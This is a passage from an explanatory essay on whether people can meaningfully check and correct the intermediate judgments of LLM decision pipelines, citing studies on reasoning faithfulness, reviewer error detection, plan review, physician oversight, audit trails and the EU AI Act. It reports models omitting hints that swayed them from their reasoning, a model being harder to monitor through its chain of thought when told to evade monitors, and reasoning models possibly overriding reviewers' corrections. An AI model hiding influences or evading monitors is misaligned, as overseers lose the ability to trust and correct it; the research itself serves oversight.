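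Jia and Mu inserted errors but did not repair any, so their figures don't show how often corrections work. They also tested a DeepSeek model trained to reason at length, which followed corrupted steps less often. This is useful when an edit is wrong, but it might also lead a model to undo a reviewer's correction that conflicts with its own assessment of the evidence.

An edit that changes the answer doesn't prove that the original step produced the original answer, because the model may simply reread the altered text. To separate the step's effect from the effect of rereading, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, left the text alone and changed the model's internal activity. Their problems were chains of two to six lookups among made-up names. They recorded the model's activity as it wrote a step with a different result, then copied that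 activity into the original run at the same step. In Qwen3-4B, a small model, this switched the answer to the predicted alternative in 76.9% of cases, compared with 88.2% for editing the text.

The higher figure is closer to the chance that a reviewer's edit takes effect, while the lower one is better evidence about whether the displayed step explains the decision the model had already made. Both are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because a model can't guess the result of a lookup among invented names. In an even smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the lower figure fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six, so Jia and Mu's finding that harder problems make the steps matter more doesn't hold for every model and task.

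Asking a model to explain its steps doesn't seem to make its answers depend much more on them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the sentiment of 100 short texts and had to say why each step was necessary. It wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but a measure of how much its answers depended on individual steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. A different prompt raised that measure by 8.7 points but cut accuracy from 95% to 76%. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that some steps come after the model has settled on an answer. Cutting the reasoning off at one of those steps preserved or improved the answer more often than cutting it off at a comparable step elsewhere. A reviewer who corrects such a step therefore probably won't change the answer.

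### Influences that nobody wrote down

A reviewer can correct only the judgments that a model writes down. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a suggested answer in the prompt could sway a model whose written reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes that work and a 2025 Anthropic study that gave two reasoning models hints about the answers to exam questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

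Young repeated the test with 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. The models' rates of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so low rates are not inevitable. The exact percentages are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. By a simple keyword count, models acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in the answer shown to the user, so it matters which of the two a reviewer reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined cases where a model followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer and found no acknowledgment in either place in 11.8% of them.

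Suppose the market report given to a farming pipeline says that experienced growers prefer avocados. If the model makes the final choice, this remark can change the recommendation without changing the forecast or ranking. The farmer could then correct every displayed judgment without removing the remark's influence. If code makes the choice, the remark can affect the recommendation only by changing a probability, a ranking or the list of scenarios. The farmer might not learn why a probability is too high, but can still dispute it.

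Splitting the work between separate conversations can reduce such influences. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of Claude on 1,200 questions, comparing an ordinary chain of thought with two ways of breaking a question into smaller ones. The model answered the smaller questions either all in one conversation or each in its own, where it couldn't see the original question.

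| | Chain of thought | Smaller questions, one conversation | Smaller questions, separate conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity of the answer to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt favours an answer | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Breaking up the question made the answer depend more on the written steps, even within one conversation. But only using separate conversations made the model less susceptible to a misleading prompt, and this lowered accuracy by about four points. A pipeline developer could apply this by asking for the drought forecast before the model learns which crops are available. The model then has less opportunity to shape the forecast around a crop it favours, although the market report's optimism could still have influenced it.

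Newer models' reasoning isn't necessarily easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour is harder to detect by reading its chain of thought. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they are weak evidence about an ordinary recommendation on what to plant. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

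### Systems built for correction

Some designs force every decision through judgments that a person can edit. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of a trained network estimates features that doctors have names for, such as a bone spur or a narrowed joint, from an image such as a knee X-ray. A second part predicts the diagnosis from those estimates alone. A doctor who sees that there is no bone spur can set that estimate to zero, and the second part recalculates the diagnosis. But if the network reports a bone spur as 0.73 instead of yes or no, training may have encoded other information about the image in the decimals, and the doctor's correction would erase it.

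Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, apply the idea to arguments. A language model writes an argument for a claim and one against it, then gives each a score from 0 to 1. The claim has a starting score *b*. If the supporting argument scores *s* and the attacking argument scores *a*, the final score is

*b* − *b*(*a* − *s*) when the attack is stronger, and
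*b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*) when the support is stronger.

The system calls a claim true if its final score is above 0.5. In one example, it wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user who noticed the argument's faulty reasoning could change the verdict to true by lowering that score to 0.5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the claim starts at 0.5 and has a supporting argument with a score of 0.7. The correction raises the final score from 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, where 0.2 is the gap between the attacking and supporting scores.

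Freedman and colleagues prove that lowering the score of an attacking argument can never lower the claim's score, but this doesn't guarantee that the verdict will change. With the same invented numbers, lowering the attack only to 0.8 gives the claim a score of 0.45, so it is still judged false. A correction can also have less effect if the model has written the same bad argument twice in different words, so the user has to find both copies. The formula combines several attacks into 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…, so two attacks at 0.9 count as 0.99. Lowering one of them to 0.5 reduces the total only to 0.95, and the claim's score rises from 0.355 to 0.375.

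The starting score is a larger problem for an audit. Freedman and colleagues tested a fixed score of 0.5, so that the result depended only on the arguments, and a score estimated by the model. The estimated score was usually more accurate. On medical claims with GPT-4o, accuracy was 83% with the estimated score and 74% with the fixed one, while asking the model directly gave 85%. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the model's direct opinion of the claim, which the arguments don't explain. A claim that starts at 0.9 is still judged true unless the attack outscores the support by more than 0.44. A user can also edit the starting score, but has no argument to examine when choosing a new value.

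Freedman and colleagues didn't test whether users' corrections make the verdicts more accurate. Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026), in *ArgLLM-App*, put the method on a public website where people can contest the arguments, which would make such a test easier. For now, Somov and colleagues' experiments give a better idea of what corrections do, but the corrections came from an answer key, so the experiments don't show whether people choose the right ones.

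Most of these corrections also apply only to a single case, so the system can repeat the mistake in later ones. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Deil, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes a system that reuses the same general arguments about each option in every case, and tests it on treatment recommendations for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. If an oncologist corrects an argument about a treatment, the change carries over to later patients, much as a corrected probability in BIRD carries over to later sites. A mistaken correction would also carry over. A hospital could limit that risk by rerunning past cases with the proposed change and having a second oncologist review every patient whose recommendation changes.

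## Do people find the errors when they inspect intermediate judgments?

A farmer who uses DeLLMa to choose among four crops can in principle read everything behind the recommendation. In Liu and colleagues' main setting, GPT-4 ranks 256 outcomes in about ten batches of 32. Each batch produces 496 pairwise preferences, so a single recommendation is based on roughly 5,000. But checking them all at a hundred an hour would take more than a week of full-time work.

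If the farmer's own preferences are consistent, the farmer can check a ranking by comparing each outcome only with the one directly below it, because if every neighbouring pair is in the right order, the whole list is too. That reduces the work to 31 comparisons per ranking and about 310 in total, which would take three hours. Most of them will be close calls, which are tiring to judge and matter little, but an outcome that GPT-4 had badly misplaced should stand out next to its neighbours.

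### Checking a sample

An auditor who doesn't have time to check every preference can check a random sample. If a share *p* of the preferences is wrong, the probability that all *n* preferences in the sample are correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So an auditor who checks 100 preferences and finds no errors can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the preferences are wrong.

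But 3% of 5,000 is still 150 wrong preferences, and a random sample can easily miss the ones that matter. If ten particular errors changed the decision, a sample of 100 would have only about an 18% chance of including any of them. DeLLMa's rankings are fairly safe from this because the code averages over so many comparisons. The forecast is more vulnerable to such errors, since one wrong label for drought can change the recommendation. A choice among four crops needs only about 30 labels, so the farmer should read all of them and sample only the rankings.

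A sample without errors is also unlikely. The published agreement rates are consistent with a GPT-4 error rate between 7% and 33%, depending on the assumptions, and even at 7% a sample of 100 would contain about seven mistakes. The auditor would therefore be estimating the error rate instead of ruling errors out. If the sample contained 10 mistakes, the true rate would probably be between 5% and 18%.

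An auditor who finds no errors in a sample of *n* preferences can put an upper limit of 3/*n* on the error rate only if they would recognise every error. If they catch only a share *h* of errors, the limit rises to 3/(*hn*). An auditor who catches half of all errors and finds none in 100 preferences can conclude only that fewer than 6% are wrong. Researchers have to measure *h* by giving people judgments that contain known errors.

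### Hits and false alarms

The hit rate, *h* in that formula, is the share of wrong judgments that a reviewer rejects. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of correct judgments that the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two rates into two other numbers. Sensitivity, written *d*′, measures how well the reviewer tells wrong judgments from correct ones. The decision criterion, *c*, measures how readily the reviewer rejects anything at all:

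*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)).

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A negative *c* means that the reviewer leans toward rejecting. Here are two invented reviewers:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate | 80% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 49% |
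| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0 | −0.8 |

Suppose two reviewers each read 1,000 judgments, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewer A rejects 80 wrong ones and 180 correct ones, while Reviewer B rejects 95 wrong ones and 441 correct ones. B is no better than A at telling right from wrong, only more willing to reject judgments, but would look better if we counted only the errors found. Training might raise a reviewer's sensitivity (how well they tell right from wrong), whereas an instruction to "be more careful" may only shift their criterion (how readily they reject).

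### What the list leaves out

Reading a list carefully doesn't reveal what is missing from it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had branches for causes such as the battery, fuel system and ignition, plus one for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to that last branch. A different group saw the diagram without three branches to which the first group had attributed 39% of failures. Their estimate for "all other problems" should have been about 47%, but it was only 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for much of what was missing.

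A farmer reading DeLLMa's forecast is in a worse position because the forecast has no branch for other problems, such as labour costs or a late frost.

Clear presentation may make omissions harder to notice. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports an experiment with four kinds of explanation of machine-learning models. Participants were good at interpreting what an explanation stated but struggled to identify what it left unspecified. They were also more likely to misread the unspecified parts of the kinds of explanation they understood best. A table of factors and likelihoods is very easy to understand, so a reader might well assume that it is complete. Before opening the forecast, the farmer could list what might go wrong next season, and then check whether the model had left out anything on the list.

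### When people can see the workings

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether showing people how a model works helps them catch its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for every bathroom.

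The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, although a third bathroom adds little to the value of a one-bedroom flat. The researchers included a flat like that at the end, and the model priced it far too high. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with prices closer to the US average gave the same result.

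People who saw a formula with only two inputs understood the model better, in that they were better at predicting its output, but they still corrected its large mistake less. This is a problem for anyone who treats understanding as a sign that oversight works.

People who had the model's help estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately than people without it, but they would have done better still by copying the model. The model overpriced a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who had never seen a model gave the best estimates for that apartment, because the model's estimate pulled the others toward its error.

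The last two experiments suggest why. In the third, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and then revised their estimates. Seeing the formula was no longer a disadvantage. In the fourth, some participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People corrected the price more when they saw the message, and again seeing the formula made no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the details of the formula distracted people from the apartment itself.

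That explanation is plausible, but the warning also included a request to take the odd layout into account, which is close to telling people to change the price. The warning appeared only on apartments that the model had overpriced, so the experiment can't show whether it made people more discerning or just more willing to disagree. A developer would want to know how people respond to the same warning next to a correct prediction, because an automatic detector of unusual cases will flag many correct predictions too. The participants were members of the public with no special knowledge of apartments, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms without help.

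For DeLLMa, a similar warning might flag a season in which drought ends but every yield falls. This would direct the farmer to a few of the 256 outcomes, but the developer would first have to decide what counts as unusual.

### When checking is worth the effort

People may also miss errors because looking for them takes work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats overreliance, or accepting a system's output when it is wrong, as the result of people weighing effort against benefits. A person can accept the answer, do the task alone, or use an explanation to check the answer. If checking takes as much effort as doing the task, an explanation shouldn't reduce overreliance, which the paper offers as a reason so many earlier experiments found that explanations didn't help.

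In the experiments, people solved mazes with a simulated AI that suggested the exit. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested route easier to check. They didn't help on easy mazes, which people could solve almost as quickly as they could read the explanation. Offering more money for correct answers also reduced overreliance. A farmer with a year's income at stake may therefore check recommendations more carefully than an employee who approves forty a day and gains nothing by finding a mistake.

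Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation helps a person outperform the system alone only if it makes the answer easier to verify than to work out from scratch. The person has to accept the system's correct answers and reject its wrong ones, and a description of how the system reached an answer doesn't by itself show whether the answer is correct. A route drawn through a maze is easy to verify because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations don't make verification easier, and Fok and Weld think this is why people who receive them so rarely outperform the system.

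By this standard, some of a pipeline's intermediate judgments are much more useful than others. Anyone with a calculator could have caught GPT-4's small mistake in the grapefruit revenue. The farmer can't verify "Continued drought: very likely" on its own, but could check a link to this month's reservoir levels. A preference between two seasons is even harder to check, because the farmer has to form their own preference before comparing it with the model's.

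People can also read a judgment to correct it with what they already know, which the argument leaves out. A grower who knows that the local packing plant is about to close can replace the model's forecast for supply-chain disruption, though they can't verify it. The intermediate judgment gives the grower a place to put that information, even if the judgment is useless as evidence that the model is right. This only helps when the grower has information the model lacks, so it doesn't fix a judgment that is wrong for reasons no reviewer knows about.

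### Plans that looked right

Reviewing a language model's plan is closer to auditing a decision pipeline than pricing apartments is. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people an assistant that wrote a step-by-step plan for an errand and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers chose six errands, three with correct plans and three with flawed ones. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some neither. All of them said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome.

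The table covers the two groups who couldn't edit the plans, so they all judged the same text. The last column shows how often the assistant completed the errand correctly when nobody intervened.

| Errand | Plan | Distrusted the plan (each group) | Correct result without help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11%, 20% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 21%, 11% | 78% |
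| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 10%, 3% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 6%, 3% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 13%, 16% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 19%, 19% | 6% |

On average, participants distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the correct ones, so as a group they showed no ability to tell the two apart. If an auditor who catches 13% of errors found none in a sample of 100 judgments, the true error rate could still be as high as 23%.

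This is somewhat unfair to the participants. He and colleagues counted a plan as flawed if it scored below full marks on their five-point scale, but the flawed credit card plan usually worked, so trusting it was reasonable. The correct plan for Japan usually failed because the assistant picked an unsuitable itinerary when carrying it out. Judged by results, people did slightly better. They distrusted the plan in 17% of cases for the two that almost always failed, and in 10% for the two that almost always succeeded. Still, more than four in five people trusted a currency plan that never worked. The plan put two transactions into one step, and the assistant carried out only one. The tutorial had told participants about this kind of mistake.

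Letting people edit the plans raised the success rate on that errand only from zero to between 10% and 13%. Editing also damaged plans that had been correct. The average quality of all three fell, and the assistant set the alarm correctly 75% and 82% of the time in the two groups with editing, compared with 95% and 89% in the two groups without it. A reviewer who can't spot errors will damage correct plans in this way, because most of their changes will be to parts that were already right.

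Approving each action worked better for one errand, the trip to Japan. People who could intervene during execution got the right result 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for the others. They could check the proposed itinerary against the dates and places listed in the request. Across all six errands, none of the four arrangements was significantly more successful than the others, and involvement made the work more demanding.

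The participants were online workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, and the bank account held no real money. People probably check transfers of their own money more carefully. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and newer models would make fewer mistakes of this kind. People might not be better at finding the remaining mistakes, though, because a stronger model may also write more convincing plans.

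### Physicians with a draft diagnosis

Experts who expect to be held responsible for a decision might review more carefully. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text but leaves all medical advice to a doctor. Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. After each interview, g-AMIE wrote a structured note with the patient's history, a diagnosis and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient.

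Twenty experienced physicians reviewed the notes on a screen that also showed the full interview. They could edit any part of a note, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. For comparison, they also reviewed notes by early-career physicians and by a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, without knowing who or what had conducted the interview. Other physicians then rated the notes before and after editing.

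The reviewers sent g-AMIE's message, with or without changes, in 93.3% of cases. Judging by the ratings, their edits rarely made the diagnoses better:

| Effect of the edits on the rated diagnosis | Cases, out of 60 |
| --- | --- |
| Better | 4 |
| No change | 43 |
| Worse | 13 |

g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was already correct in 81.7% of cases, by an automated comparison with the answer key, so in most cases the reviewers had no error in it to correct. The same reviewers improved the diagnoses more often when they edited the notes of early-career physicians (12 of 60) and of nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 of 60), who had been right less often. The reviewers could therefore find mistakes, at least when there were more of them.

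Some of the 13 cases that got worse may not reflect bad medicine either. The reviewers often shortened the note by deleting g-AMIE's long justification of its diagnosis, and a rater might mark the note down for that without thinking the patient was worse off. Vedadi and colleagues also suspect that the reviewers and raters had different purposes in mind, such as billing or explaining things to the patient.

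The reviewers judged that about 40% of the sections they read, across all three sources, needed changes likely to matter clinically. But the independent physicians found no significant overall improvement in the diagnoses or management plans after editing. They rated the reviewers' final decision on g-AMIE's cases as appropriate only half the time, and their usual complaint was that the reviewer hadn't edited the note properly. A hospital that judged oversight by the number of edits its doctors made could easily overestimate how well it was working.

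Vedadi and colleagues report that the reviewers consistently corrected one kind of error, invented or misremembered details from the patient interview, although the paper gives no rate. Both g-AMIE and the human clinicians sometimes made such errors. In one case g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and argued on that basis that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. The interview was on the same screen, so a physician could check such details by reading it. This fits Fok and Weld's argument well. Deciding whether the diagnosis itself was right required the physician to redo most of the original work.

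Reviewing saved physicians about 40% of the time that a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study, but this limits how much of the original work they could have repeated. Because the researchers didn't plant errors in the notes, the study can't measure what share of errors the physicians caught. Planting some, for example by moving a dangerous diagnosis from first place to fourth in some of the notes, would make the study a much better test of whether a physician's signature protects the patient.

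### When the reviewer is another model

If people can't read 5,000 preferences, a developer might want to have a second model read them. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five language models as reviewers in *Beyond Accuracy*. No people reviewed these tasks, so the results are not evidence about human oversight.

Each of the 19 tasks asked for a restaurant that met several requirements, such as a low price, good food and good service. The reviewing model saw the candidates, some customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which it had to accept or reject. The recommended restaurant either met every requirement or failed exactly one, and the evidence of a failure was always on the screen. The researchers varied the "procedural trace", their term for the account of how the assistant had reached its recommendation, from nothing to a long list of checks. For bad recommendations,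 the longest trace included a false claim that the assistant had confirmed the requirement the restaurant failed.

In half of the trials, the customer reviews had no label showing which restaurant they described. The table combines the five models' answers in those trials.

| Trace | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
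| Detailed checks | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed checks and an extra claim of verification | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Confident traces led the models to reject more good recommendations, not to accept more bad ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the traces shifted the models' criterion but left their sensitivity intact. The false alarms make the shift in criterion clear, but the claim about sensitivity is less certain because *d*′ has no finite value when a reviewer catches every error. The figures in the last two rows therefore depend on a standard correction for extreme rates and on the number of trials. The errors were also too easy to show whether a trace makes a subtle mistake harder to find.

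Unlabelled evidence caused many of the false alarms. In about 60% of the false alarms in these trials, the model's explanation cited uncertainty about which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurant's name eliminated that explanation and cut false alarms substantially. With the longest trace, Qwen3-Next-80B wrongly rejected 96% of good recommendations without the names and 65% with them. The remaining false alarms increased with the length of the trace in the three openly available models, but changed little in the other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

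A developer also could not use reported confidence to filter out the mistakes of Qwen, the worst model. Its confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

False alarms also create work, because someone has to look at each rejected judgment. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, the detailed trace is worth having only if a missed error is about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Good recommendations will usually be more common than bad ones. If only 10% are bad and the rates stay the same, the break-even point rises to about 135 times. In a pipeline with thousands of mostly correct judgments, a reviewing model that rejected good ones this often would send a large share of them back to the people whose workload it was supposed to reduce.

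A developer could easily apply the labelling result to DeLLMa by naming the relevant crop in every extract from the market report. The labels would probably help human readers too, although nobody in this experiment tested that.

### Can required oversight make things worse?

Liu and colleagues warn that a system like theirs could cause significant financial losses, and suggest that users either test it extensively in the field or combine it with analysts' judgment. The second is the usual response to doubts about an automated system, and many organisations and governments put a person in charge of reviewing it.

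Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. He argued that the evidence suggests people can't perform the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed system because officials can point to the reviewer as a safeguard. When something goes wrong, the blame then falls on the reviewer instead of on those who chose the system. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show by experiment that its form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm's use.

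The experiments with plans support the first step. A bank that let customers approve a plan like the one for exchanging currency could truthfully say that a person had authorised every transfer, even though most of them had trusted a plan that never worked. A brochure could similarly present the 93.3% acceptance rate for g-AMIE's messages as proof of quality, although the rate is equally consistent with reviewers missing errors.

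But the first step is too strong as a general claim about people. Seeing the formula stopped being a disadvantage once people had written down their own price or received a warning about an odd apartment. Physicians corrected false details when they had the interview in front of them. Some travellers rescued their trip when they could compare the itinerary with their request. In these cases the reviewer had either an independent estimate or something specific to check the output against, and a developer can arrange both. The improvements were often modest, and none of these experiments shows that review under these conditions is good enough for decisions with serious consequences.

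Green's remedy is more convincing than his pessimism. It requires evidence about a particular form of review, and that evidence is fairly easy to collect. A developer could take 100 judgments that experts had already confirmed, reverse or falsify 50 of them, and mix them all into a reviewer's normal work. If the reviewer rejects 40 of the 50 false judgments and 5 of the 50 true ones, the hit rate is 80%, with a plausible range of about 66% to 90%, and the false-alarm rate is 10%. If the reviewer rejects 7 of each, the reviewer isn't telling false judgments from true ones, and the developer should stop describing the review as a safeguard. The planted errors have to resemble the ones the model really makes, including factors missing from a list, or the test will overstate how well the reviewer catches real errors. The developer also has to remove the planted errors before anyone acts on the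 recommendation.

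## What must be recorded, and what does the law require of oversight?

A farmer who loses money planting avocados on a pipeline's advice might ask an auditor a year later why the pipeline recommended them. The auditor needs a record from the time of the decision, because the developer may have switched to a newer model since then, and running the pipeline again may reveal little about the original recommendation.

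### Reconstructing one decision

For a pipeline like DeLLMa, the record would have to include the following:

| Record | Why an auditor needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Exact model version and settings | Another version may forecast and rank differently |
| Every prompt, including the market report | One upbeat paragraph may have swayed several judgments |
| All likelihood labels and full rankings | These are the judgments that people can dispute |
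| The table that turns words into numbers | The same labels can lead to different recommendations |
| The sampled scenarios, and the batches the model ranked | Another sample may favour another crop |
| The code, including any penalty on large utilities | It sets the gaps between utilities |
| Human edits, with old and new values, author, time and reason | They show whether the recommendation took the edit into account |
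| Who approved the recommendation, and what they saw | Someone has to answer for it |

Suppose the record contains GPT-4's three climate labels ("very likely" for continued drought, then "somewhat likely" and "unlikely") but not the table that converts them to numbers. With BIRD's numbers, the probability of drought is 0.56, and avocados win in the earlier invented example. If each label on the six-step scale instead counted half as much as the one above it, the probability would be 0.76, and grapes would win by 4.2 to 3.7. Both tables are reasonable, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the recommendation followed from the labels or from a mistake in the code. This problem arises in practice, because Liu and colleagues don't print the table they used.

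Losing the sampled scenarios causes a similar problem. If the probability of drought is 0.7, grapes are slightly better than avocados, by 4.3 to 4.1. But in a random sample of 64 seasons, avocados come out ahead whenever 42 or fewer are dry, which happens about 26% of the time. Two runs with the same forecast and utilities would give different answers nearly 40% of the time. Without the original sample, an auditor who got a different answer couldn't tell whether the difference came from chance or from a fault or tampering.

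A developer could save only the random seed, the number that starts the random draw, but the seed reproduces the draw only with the same code and software versions. Saving the seasons themselves is safer and takes very little space. Saving the rankings is even more important, because GPT-4 may rank the same batch differently when asked again. With everything in the table, an auditor can repeat the arithmetic exactly, but not the judgments that went into it.

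### Audit trails

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a general design for such records. They describe a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to find out which version was running, what instructions it had and who approved it, but this information is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and emails.

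In this design, small pieces of code add an entry to a shared log whenever something relevant happens, such as a test or a change to a prompt. People also add entries when they approve a system or allow an exception to the usual controls. These entries include the name of the person responsible and their reasons. An auditor can put all the entries about one system in chronological order and see, for example, whether a change came before or after its approval.

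The log also makes tampering detectable. For each entry, software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and includes the previous entry's hash in the calculation. If a developer later changed a stored drought forecast from 0.6 to 0.8 to make the system look better, the recomputed hash would no longer match the stored one.

Someone who controls the whole log could still defeat a simple chain. They could change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, or delete the newest entries and leave a shorter chain that passes the check. Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures and outside timestamping for stronger protection. Even then, an intact chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries, which may have been false when they were written.

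The more serious problem for intermediate judgments is that the log omits their full text. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to demonstrate the design. When a model answers a request, the library stores fingerprints of the request and the answer, along with an optional short preview. A fingerprint can confirm that a saved ranking is the original, but it can't be used to recover a deleted one. Ojewale and colleagues chose this approach partly for privacy, and their design allows entries to point to fuller logs with stricter access. A bank or hospital would need those fuller logs, because an auditor would want to read the forecasts about a customer or patient.

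The library shows that developers can connect such a log to common tools. Ojewale and colleagues report no trial in which auditors used it to investigate a real decision, and they call for studies of whether a trail changes people's behaviour. They also note that a trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. Even a complete log of a forecast followed by a recommendation would look the same whether or not the model had used the forecast.

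### Records of review

Reviewers also need time to check what the system produces. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, surveyed 122 studies and organised their findings into four layers of responsibility. The model's maker documents the model, and the application's developer documents its prompts, sources and uncertainty. A named reviewer checks the output and records any override. The organisation using the system audits it, investigates incidents and gives affected people a way to object.

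In their example, a doctor asks for a summary of a patient's options for blood-thinning treatment, overrides one unsupported sentence and records why. If a later audit finds that the system declines to answer in a recurring pattern, the hospital changes the configuration and documents the change.

Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish this kind of review from ceremonial sign-off, which they say is likely when reviewers are overloaded or the output is very fluent. One of their priorities for future research is a way to match the expected volume of reviews to the reviewers' stated capacity. Suppose a bank receives 200 loan applications a day and a careful review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 67 hours, but five loan officers working seven hours each have only 35. The bank could hire more officers, use the model for fewer decisions, or review only a sample and say so.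 If its log lists all 200 applications as "reviewed", an auditor should suspect that many were not reviewed carefully.

They suggest tracking override rates and review times, which would expose that bank quickly. But an override rate doesn't show whether the officers catch errors, so the bank would still need to test them with planted errors.

Nobody has tested the framework in a working organisation, and Chaturvedi and colleagues don't claim that it is effective. It assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, so it doesn't yet cover AI agents that act on their own. They add that the framework would fail if every record were in place but someone objected to the decision rule itself. For example, a loan applicant might accept every number in the file and still object to the bank's rule of refusing anyone with more than a 10% chance of default.

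### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires some records and forms of oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses would cover a pipeline that assesses whether the farmer, borrowing as an individual, is likely to repay a loan, but not a crop adviser like DeLLMa.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. For most systems, the article doesn't list what to log. A bank that recorded each default forecast, but not the labels and rankings behind it, might therefore comply, depending on technical standards and how regulators interpret the requirement. A borrower can take years to default, but the bank generally has to keep logs for only six months, unless financial or other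 rules require longer.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
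- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These requirements are sensible, but awareness of overreliance is a modest goal given how often reviewers in experiments missed errors. The power to override a forecast is also narrower than the power to correct the judgments behind it. A loan officer who thinks the model has underestimated a farmer's income needs to change that one judgment and see the new result. A screen with only the forecast of default and a "reject" button would let the officer override the forecast but not change the income estimate, and it could plausibly still satisfy Article 14.

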